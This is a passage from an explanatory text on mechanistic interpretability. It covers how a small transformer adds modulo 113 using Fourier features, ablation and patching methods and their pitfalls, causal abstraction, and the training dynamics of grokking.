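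The last component is the map from neurons to logits. The output weights of the MLP layer and the unembedding only multiply and add, so an analyst can combine them into a single table of 113 by 512 weights. (Some information also bypasses the MLP layer through the list at the equals sign, but it contributes little to the answer.) Such a map could depend on up to 113 separate weighted sums of the neurons' activations, but this one depends almost entirely on ten, two for each key frequency. In each pair, one sum contributes to the logit for c in proportion to cos(wₖc), and the other in proportion to sin(wₖc). Measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the part of the map that these ten sums leave out is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

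If the algorithm is right, the weighted sum attached to cos(wₖc) should equal cos(wₖ(a + b)), up to a constant. This is a demanding test because the weights of the map determine which sum to calculate. The researchers calculated each of the ten sums for every pair of inputs and took its Fourier transform. For every sum, the two largest terms were the two products in the corresponding identity. The results for the cosines are below.

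| Frequency | Coefficient of cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) | Coefficient of sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) | Variance explained by cos(wₖ(a + b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% |

In the identity for cos(wₖ(a + b)), the two products have equal and opposite coefficients, and the measured coefficients are close to this. In the identity for sin(wₖ(a + b)), both coefficients are positive and equal, and the measured ones agree with each other to the last printed digit at all five frequencies. A single term in sin(wₖ(a + b)) explains between 93.5% and 98.2% of the variance.

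Individual neurons also contain terms that the algorithm doesn't use, such as cos(wₖa) on its own. These largely cancel when the map adds up many neurons. The network represents each coordinate of the point for a + b along a direction in the space of neuron activations, rather than in a single neuron.

This agreement between separate components is the best evidence available from reading the weights. The embedding could have been periodic for some unrelated reason. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attention heads, most of the neurons and the output map also used the same few frequencies, and the products had the signs and proportions of a trigonometric identity.

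### What reading cannot establish

The researchers chose to look at the weights in the Fourier basis, and a different choice might have hidden the structure. For example, earlier researchers applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks trained on modular multiplication and reported that the networks used all the frequencies, with no sparse structure. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network with the same design as the addition network to multiply modulo 113. With the ordinary transform, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its power at one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers, 496 of the neurons did.

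The new order comes from the powers of 3. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them modulo 113 amounts to adding their exponents, which wrap round at 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. The same embedding weights had no clear key frequencies with the numbers in the usual order, but had four when Nguyen listed the numbers by exponent.

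A poorly chosen basis can easily make an orderly network look disordered, so the earlier finding that multiplication uses every frequency was correct but misleading. A basis is much less likely to make a disordered network look orderly, because random weights spread over all the frequencies. The sparse embedding of the addition network is therefore good evidence of real structure. Nguyen knew which order to try because mathematicians have a complete theory of multiplication modulo a prime, but there is no comparable theory for most of what a large language model does.

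Finding the waves also doesn't explain why training produced them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even though Fourier features can represent modular addition, training won't necessarily find them. It also criticizes an earlier theoretical analysis for assuming that the Fourier basis was relevant to the task.

The formulas also don't describe all of the network's behaviour. The activations of 79 neurons don't closely follow a single frequency, and about 5% of the variance in the logits remains unexplained. The network only receives 113 points on each circle, but its weights also determine what would happen at the points in between. Fuentes and colleagues tested this by slightly moving the point for one of the numbers and measuring how the MLP layer's contribution to the logits changed. If the layer carried out the angle addition exactly, moving the input round a tiny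 circle would move the output round a tiny circle. In the trained network, the output typically traced an ellipse between 1.9 and 2.6 times as long as it was wide. At frequency 42, it went round in the opposite direction for about 21% of the positions tested.

These results don't contradict the algorithm, because the network never receives inputs between whole numbers when it does addition. They show that the formulas summarise its behaviour on whole numbers, and that its weights compute something less tidy.

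The most important limit is that a good fit does not establish a cause. An analyst who looked only at the embedding would have counted frequency 31 as a sixth key frequency and assumed that the network relied on it. Reading the output map corrected that mistake, but the same doubt applies to any pattern in the weights or activations. The 5% of the variance that the formula does not explain might contain a second mechanism that contributes to the answer, and a component that closely matches a wave might have little effect on the answer. The same circles are also compatible with a different way of combining them, called the "pizza" algorithm, which other researchers found in similar networks. Nanda and colleagues describe the periodic patterns as only suggestive evidence. They went on to delete frequencies from the network's calculations and showed that it fails without the key ones.

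## Testing a proposed mechanism by changing the network

If the addition network depends on frequency 14 and does not use frequency 20, removing 14 should damage its answers, while removing 20 should change almost nothing. To test such predictions, a researcher changes one thing inside the network, lets the rest of the calculation run with its usual weights, and compares the output with the output of an unchanged run.

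### Ablation and patching

An ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Suppose that a neuron's activation varies with the input between 4 and 6 and averages 5. Zero ablation sets it to 0. This removes the information the neuron carries about the input, along with a steady 5 that later components may rely on, so the damage can overstate the neuron's importance. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5 on every input, which removes only the information. Resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, picked at random, so the replacement (4.3, for example) is always a value the neuron actually takes.

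The mean can also be an unusual value. In the addition network, for example, the average of the 113 points on a circle is the centre, which is not the point for any number. Resampling would instead substitute the point for another number.

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model completing sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that matters for recalling the location.

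Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that activation patching and resampling ablation are the same operation, also called an interchange intervention. Researchers tend to call it ablation when they want to see what the network loses, and patching when they want to see which behaviour the inserted activation causes.

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, while path patching changes only a single connection. If an attention head feeds two neurons, the researcher can give one neuron the head's activation from the other input while the second neuron still receives the original. Any change in the output must have come through the first neuron. Barez and colleagues note that path patching locates the flow of information more precisely but takes more computation, because a network has many paths.

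### Necessary components and sufficient circuits

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it. A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores:

    necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated) / (normal performance)
    sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (normal performance)

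The two scores can differ. For example, suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. A and B each detect the same property of the input and output 5 when it is present. C outputs the larger of the two values, and the higher C's output, the better the network performs the task.

| Components left working | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and C | 5 |
| A and B | 0 |
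| C | 0 |

C needs either A or B to produce any output, so removing one of them has no effect, but removing both leaves C with no output. The pair therefore has a necessity score of 1, even though A and B each score 0. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would probably conclude, wrongly, that only C matters.

Testing sufficiency shows that A matters, because A and C together reproduce the full output. But a researcher who stopped there would have a circuit that leaves out B. Someone who relied on that circuit and deleted A to remove the behaviour would find the behaviour unchanged.

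### Interventions on the addition network

Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their network. Its normal loss on pairs outside the training set is 0.000000241, compared with about 4.73 for giving every answer equal probability.

| Change | Loss | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000241 | |
| Replace 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 0.000000248 | +3% |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activations | 0.000000055 | −77% |
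| Remove every non-key frequency from the logits | 0.000000072 | −70% |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' activations | 0.000000119 | −50% |
| Remove the ten key directions | 5.27 | worse than guessing |

The 433 neurons are those that a single key frequency describes well. Replacing their activations with the values from the formulas had no effect on accuracy, so whatever the formulas miss about these neurons hardly matters. But the test didn't change the other 79 neurons, which might have been doing something important.

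The tests on the ten directions, which are the weighted sums that the output map uses, cover all 512 neurons. The network did slightly better than before when the researchers kept only these ten sums, and it failed completely when they removed the sums and kept everything else. The ten directions are therefore sufficient and necessary, at least for the step from neurons to logits.

A loss of 5.27 is worse than a uniform guess would give because the damaged network still assigns higher probabilities to some answers than to others. Those probabilities no longer have much to do with the sum, and the loss penalises a confident wrong answer more heavily than a uniform guess.

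Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits, one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Those 51 include frequency 31, which is clearly present in the embedding. Their removal serves as a control because it shows that deleting a frequency doesn't always break the network.

The researchers also tested whether the network benefits from the 5% of the variance in the logits that the formula with five cosines leaves unexplained. When they replaced the real logits with the formula's values, the loss fell by about 80%, to 0.000000047. This suggests that any second mechanism in the remainder does not improve the network's predictions.

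All of these interventions act on the neurons or on what comes after them, so they provide less evidence about the attention heads. They also would not by themselves distinguish between different ways of combining a and b that produce the same waves in a + b.

### Why deleting parts can improve a network

Removing most of the network's frequencies improves it, but only slightly in absolute terms. A 70% fall in the loss means that the probability of the correct answer rises from about 0.99999976 to 0.99999993, which can happen without any answer changing.

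Removing irrelevant activity can lower a network's loss simply by reducing random variation in the logits. When a network is very confident, each wrong answer adds to the loss in proportion to e raised to the power of its logit, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If some irrelevant activity raises a wrong answer's logit by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, it multiplies that answer's contribution by 7.39 on the first half and by 0.14 on the second, an average of 3.76. Removing the activity would cut the loss by 73%.

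The loss was already close to zero, so training put little pressure on the network to remove this activity. Some of it may also be left over from an earlier stage, when the network had memorised its training pairs. Nanda and colleagues used versions of these ablations to track that stage during training.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters, but a proposed mechanism also specifies what each part computes. Two stricter procedures test that computation by treating the hypothesis as a program.

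Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the addition study, and other researchers introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Barez and colleagues describe its central idea, which is to swap activations between inputs that are equivalent according to the hypothesis. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Write the hypothesis as a program, and match each variable in the program to a component.
2. For each component, pick another input at random on which its variable has the same value.
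3. Replace the component's activation with its activation on that other input. Where the program has no use for a component, take the activation from any input at all.
4. Check whether the network still performs as well as before.

In the addition network, the two sums for frequency 14 should depend only on a + b modulo 113. To test this, a researcher could run the network on 70 + 50 but replace its sums for frequency 14 with those from a run on 3 + 4, and its sums for frequency 35 with those from a run on 100 + 20. All three pairs add up to 7 modulo 113, so the answer should still be 7 and the network should be about as confident as before. If the sums also depended on the difference between a and b, mixing them could lower performance and show that the hypothesis was wrong.

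Passing the test is informative only if the hypothesis allows many swaps. A program that treats every input as different would always pass, because the researcher would never replace anything.

Causal abstraction uses swaps that should change the output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that receives four numbers and computes the following program:

    left = (x1 == x2)
    right = (x3 == x4)
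    answer = (left == right)

One neuron in the network calculates x1 − x2 and another calculates x2 − x1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their activations are equal only when x1 and x2 are equal, so this pair corresponds to the variable "left". Another pair corresponds to "right".

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. On 0, 1, 0, 0, the left pair doesn't match. If we replace the value of "left" in the program's run on the first input with its value from the second, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes true. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the two corresponding neurons, and the network's answer also becomes true, as predicted.

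The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree. A score of 100% means the program correctly predicts the network's behaviour under every swap tested, a much stronger result than predicting its ordinary outputs.

### Unnatural states and compensation

Critics of these methods point out that an intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Resampling reduces this problem because each activation comes from a real input, but the combination of activations may still be one that no real input would produce. For example, a model processing text about the Colosseum doesn't normally have one component in the state it would be in for text about the Eiffel Tower.

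The best way to answer this objection is to repeat the test with different kinds of ablation and see whether the result holds. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends a set of complementary checks because a circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation used. The objection applies only weakly to the interventions on the addition network. After the neurons, that network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so there are no later neurons or heads to react strangely to an unusual value.

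An ablation can also do too little damage because later components make up for the loss. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that some normally inactive components of large language models become active after an ablation. This resembles the example with A and B, except that B would become active only after A was ablated. This compensation is harder to detect because B is inactive when the network runs normally.

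Researchers can respond by ablating several components together, or by holding later components at their original activations so that they can't compensate. Neither solves the problem completely, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that a small circuit is rarely both necessary and sufficient.

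### Patches that open a dormant path

A researcher can also patch a single direction in activation space and leave all the others unchanged. This is useful when no single neuron represents the quantity of interest. Distributed alignment search finds the direction by training it until patching along it changes the network's output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three neurons, whose activations are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

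    0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

In normal use, the output comes entirely from h₃, because h₁ has no effect on it and h₂, which could affect it, is always zero. Suppose we patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the run on 1 and 5 in the run on 5, so the patch raises it by 4, adding 2 to each neuron. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

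Patching h₃ would have given exactly the same result. The original patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ can change the output, although h₁ and h₂ are not connected when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

The researchers found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Paul met, Paul gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching reduced the preference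 by only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that h₃, the neuron that actually determines the output in the small example, would also count as an illusion under the same test. Part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output, because a change in h₃ can cancel a change in h₂. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. A large drop in this test therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

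They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a direction in the residual stream. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts nearly half of the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

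The reply is convincing about the test, but in the small network, a successful patch along h₁ and h₂ would still mislead anyone who wanted to know which neurons normally carry the number. Makelov and colleagues recommend further evidence about how the rest of the network uses a direction, and Wu and colleagues insist on testing the direction on examples that weren't used to find it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since described a related failure. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Swapping "man" for "woman" along a direction that combines this neuron with the model's real direction for verb number can then change "is" to "are", which would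 suggest that the subject's gender controls the verb. The researchers also found such features in trained models, in a grammar task and in two-digit addition.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction needs a rule, called an alignment map, that matches the network's activations to the program's variables. In the example with four numbers, the rule was whether two neurons had equal activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task.

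The main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly, and that for any output, each layer has a state that can produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can then perform the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network. It can identify the input from the activations, calculate the program's variable from that input, and translate each swap into a state that produces the output the program predicts.

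This happens in practice too. In a version of the task with names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task at all.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can pick out directions but can't calculate much by themselves. Linear maps scored close to 100% only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. But they would miss a variable encoded in a more complicated way, and parasite features show that they aren't a complete safeguard.

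Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on a different set. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guide to which maps to accept. A map should keep working on new cases if it has found a variable the network uses, and should fail if it has only memorised how to produce the right outputs.

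### Recommended practice in 2026

Barez and colleagues recommend four tests for a proposed circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit, ablates everything else, swaps the circuit's activations between inputs, and measures the effect on unrelated behaviours. They advise comparing both ablations with ablations of random sets of the same number of components. Without that comparison, a large drop in performance may only show that removing any set of that many components would harm the network.

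The check on unrelated behaviours hardly applies to the addition network, which has only one task. It matters much more in a language model, where deleting a component that helps with almost everything would make it look necessary for whichever behaviour the researcher was studying.

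## Watching the mechanism form during training

The network that adds modulo 113 did not use angles from the start. Early in training, it got every training pair right but most other pairs wrong, and this lasted for thousands of epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here takes one training step because each step uses all the training pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%.

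Grokking is a rise in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps, barely generalised before step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. They also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, and found that they could trace a loop through the numbers by repeatedly adding 8. Because the plot came from a trained network, it didn't show when the loop had formed.

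### Two measurements from the finished circuit

Test accuracy can't distinguish a network that has only memorised its training pairs from one that is halfway to a general method, because both fail on unseen pairs. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network uses, so they could look for those frequencies in earlier versions of it. They turned two of their ablations into measurements:

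- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies. If it falls, the circuit is getting better at addition, whatever the rest of the network is doing.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. If it rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network is coming to depend on the circuit for answers that it used to get in another way.

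Suppose a network has only memorised a table that gives the correct answer a logit of 10 on the training pairs and sets every other logit to 0. The table's content is spread over a very large number of waves, so removing the key frequencies only lowers the correct answer's logit to about 9.7, and the excluded loss stays close to zero. Keeping only the key frequencies leaves that logit at about 0.3, so the restricted loss is about 4.5, barely better than the 4.7 of a uniform guess. A network that relies entirely on the circuit has a high excluded loss and a restricted loss close to zero.

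Restricted accuracy would be a poor substitute for restricted loss. The filter averages the logits over pairs with the same sum, including training pairs, so even a lookup table of memorized training answers would rank the right answer first on nearly every unseen pair, though by a tiny margin.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues divided the training run into three phases.

| Measurement | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
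|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high | falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Sparsity in the Fourier basis | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The last row uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong and about 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest are absent.

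The training and test losses barely changed during circuit formation, but over those 8,000 epochs the network gradually replaced one way of answering the training pairs with another. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, in the cleanup phase.

A simple model shows how a network can contain the circuit and still fail on unseen pairs. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 5 and every wrong answer 0, while leftovers from memorisation add a random amount to each of the 113 logits. If those amounts have a standard deviation of about 3, the highest of the 112 wrong logits is around 7.5, and the network is right only about a fifth of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1 while the circuit stays the same, the highest wrong logit is around 2.5, and the network is right about 99% of the time. In the real network, the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit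 was still improving, and the boundary between the last two phases isn't sharp.

### The role of weight decay

A network that already fits its training data can reduce its loss only slightly by switching to a new method. Weight decay drives the change instead, because it favours smaller weights. Memorising more pairs takes more total weight, while the circuit needs the same amount for any number of pairs. The network can therefore reduce its total weight without raising the training loss by relying less on memorisation and more on the circuit. In the addition network, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

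When Nanda and colleagues trained the same design without weight decay, it never grokked. The excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the network never formed the circuit, rather than forming it without the later cleanup. With weaker weight decay, grokking still happened but took longer.

Pressures other than weight decay can also produce grokking. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, produced it without weight decay in all three runs at each of two settings. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their division run, although they found in other experiments that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the training algorithm, which often accompany grokking in runs without weight decay, also favour the simpler solution.

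If the resources needed for memorising matter, so should the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised without a delay. Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues (2023) with two successful predictions from the same reasoning. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. The other is "semi-grokking", a delayed rise that stops short of full accuracy. These predictions are stronger evidence for the theory than an explanation fitted to known results, because they could have turned out to be wrong.

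Later work looks more closely at how the weights shrink. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates a network whose weights shrink while its training loss stays at exactly zero. Generalisation still arrives late, after about 1,000 steps, and the numbers still end up on circles. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the memorising solution's size to the general solution's size. One would expect this if weights shrink by a fixed percentage per step. At 0.1% per step, halving a weight takes about 700 steps, and halving it again takes another 700. The same theory predicts no delay when memorising needs no more weight than the general solution. The researchers confirmed this on sparse parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1.

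*Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes an experiment that separates the two solutions by giving 10% of the training pairs random labels. A network can only memorise those pairs, since no rule produces their labels. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training pairs, including the mislabelled ones, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a little weight decay it got nearly everything right, so a general method and memorised exceptions can coexist. With five times as much, it still generalised but forgot the mislabelled pairs. Doubling that amount stopped it from learning the task.

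### A second use of the explanation

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the final network, so the same frequencies might not have made sense of the first 14,000 epochs of training. But the excluded loss rose steadily while the training loss stayed flat, and there would be no particular reason to expect this if the circuit were only a convenient description of the final weights. The researchers found the same three phases in four more networks with different starting weights, each with its own key frequencies. Memorisation ended near epoch 1,400 in all five networks, but the later phases came at different times.

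This test partly depends on the earlier ones. The researchers had picked the frequencies that matter at the end of training, so the restricted loss was bound to end low, and only how it changed during training is informative. Both measurements also filter only the logits, so they can show when the network's answers came to depend on certain frequencies, but not when each attention head or neuron took on its role.

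A more serious limitation is that nobody could have used these measurements to predict the jump. They require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. The researchers also had no theory of how far the restricted loss must fall before test accuracy rises. They did get broadly similar curves without using the key frequencies, by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites work by Sivasankar in which another Fourier measure reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before the jump. Using such measures to predict the jump still requires knowing in advance that the network will use waves.

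### Revisions to the three phases

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, divide training differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. They trained a network without attention heads on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. Waves of many frequencies began to grow in each neuron during memorisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found the key frequencies unused in that phase. Test loss then fell sharply while the weights as a whole were still growing. Weight decay was already suppressing the unwanted frequencies, but the strongest frequency in each neuron continued to grow. He and colleagues also prove how one frequency comes to dominate. Weight decay became the dominant force only after about step 10,000, and it then slowly brought accuracy to 100%. So the jump in test performance doesn't require a fall in total weight,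 although the two networks differ in so many ways that each account may be right about its own network.

During memorisation, the network trained by He and colleagues first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image dropped to zero, and it learned those pairs afterwards.

The layers may also organise at different times. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that the output weights settle into a circle first and the embedding follows. Any training signal reaches the embedding by passing back through the output weights. Once those weights lie in a plane, the signal can only push the embedding within that plane, and weight decay removes the parts of the embedding outside it.

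Truong found that the embedding keeps simplifying for at least 10,000 steps after the jump, as measured by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses. In one network, the effective rank fell from about 48 at the jump to 12 after much longer training. In another, which never fully generalised, it was about 46 at the corresponding point and stayed near 42, so measuring only at that point would barely have distinguished the two networks. The effect was smaller in transformers, where the effective rank at the jump was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

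### Measures that need no known circuit

For most tasks nobody knows the circuit in advance, so researchers have looked for signs of hidden progress that don't require knowing it. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) take the neurons' activations at some point in training, fit a new set of output weights to them using only the training pairs, and test how well the new weights perform on unseen pairs. They never put these weights into the network.

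In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the refitted version reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The neurons had therefore become useful for addition well before the network's own output weights used them effectively. Meanwhile, the training loss varied by less than 8%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training rule that keeps the weights moving however small the gradient is, so the lead may differ under ordinary training. The training rule can also affect how many neurons share the finished computation, according to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026).

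Several other papers from 2026 try to detect the jump before it happens. *ILDR* (2026) looks at whether inputs with different answers form separate clusters in activation space, and notes that the total size of the weights usually changes too late to be a useful warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how the loss behaves around the current weights and sets its threshold at ten times the value early in training. Researchers could use these signals to decide when to look inside a network, but the signals don't identify the mechanism that is forming.

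It is also hard to know how reliable these detectors are. A detector that raises the alarm on every run will never miss a jump, so a detector's false alarm rate matters as much as its lead time. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both on held-out runs, but only five of those runs grokked and 12 did not. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when an ability will appear in an individual run, with a range of error. The researchers also tried an indicator that needed no labelled examples, but it failed when they retested it.

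## What has been proved about these mechanisms

Researchers have proved theorems about why training produces waves, mostly for networks simpler than the transformer that adds modulo 113. They have also proved guarantees about individual trained networks, sometimes using an explanation of the mechanism to shorten the proof.

Most of the theorems concern a network with one layer of neurons and no attention heads. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second and squares the sum. The transformer's neurons instead use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Squaring is easier to analyse because (u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv, which contains the product needed to add angles.

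### A solution without training

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that make such a network add modulo any whole number p. Each neuron has a frequency k, and with w = 2πk/p its weights are

    for the first number n:    cos(wn + φ₁)
    for the second number m:   cos(wm + φ₂)
    for the answer q:          cos(wq + φ₃)

The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. Gromov picks φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each neuron and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The neuron's contribution to the logit for q then includes ½cos(w(n + m − q)), which doesn't depend on the phases. Every other term keeps a random phase, so these terms largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons, leaving a peak at the correct answer. The same weights work with ReLU, although the network then needs more neurons to reach full accuracy.

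When Gromov trained such networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, as in the formula. This happened even with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence too weak to show that trained networks follow the formula, because it mainly shows that each neuron has roughly one frequency. The phases do support Gromov, but they fit the formula only approximately.

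A network of squaring neurons can also get every pair right with weights that are not sparse in the Fourier basis, so waves are not the only solution.

### Why a large margin requires waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that waves give the largest possible margin for a given total weight. The margin on one input is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any input. The total weight has to be fixed because doubling every weight in this kind of network multiplies all the logits, and therefore the margin, by eight.

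Wei and colleagues had already proved that when training penalises large weights, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks toward zero. Morwani and colleagues therefore asked which networks have that margin.

Their proof calculates how much one neuron adds to the average gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones. When the phases fit together, this amount is proportional to a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the neuron's three lists of weights (for the first number, the second number and the answer). Suppose the squares of all the strengths can add up to at most 3. A neuron that uses one frequency with strength 1 in every list gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weight evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a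 total of 0.71. The neuron therefore adds more to the gap by using a single frequency, which must be the same in all three lists.

With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each active neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.
- Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The second property holds because all the wrong answers must have the same logit, as in the lookup table with logits of 1 and 0, and this requires every frequency.

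The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied uses only five of its 56 frequencies, so the second property doesn't hold there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes squaring neurons, training on every pair, and a penalty that shrinks to almost nothing. The penalty is also unusual, because it is based on the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the square. The theorem also describes the best possible weights, which training might not reach.

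Experiments suggest that the first property still partly holds when these assumptions fail. In networks with squaring neurons and the unusual penalty, almost all of the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, typically around 90% of the power was at one frequency.

### How neurons with different phases combine

He and colleagues studied how such neurons work together in a 512-neuron ReLU network trained to add modulo 23. Both numbers share input weights, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and Gromov's condition becomes φ₃ = 2φ. In the trained network, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. All 11 frequencies were present, and within each frequency the phases were spread nearly evenly around the circle.

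The effect of this spread can be worked out for squaring neurons. For inputs x and y, a neuron with phase φ computes

    (cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ))²
      = 1 + ½cos(2wx + 2φ) + ½cos(2wy + 2φ)
          + cos(w(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(w(x − y))

The neuron contributes this value times cos(wz + 2φ) to the logit for answer z. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum of their angles. Either term averages to zero over neurons with evenly spread phases if it still contains φ.

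| Term in the square | Average after multiplying by cos(wz + 2φ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
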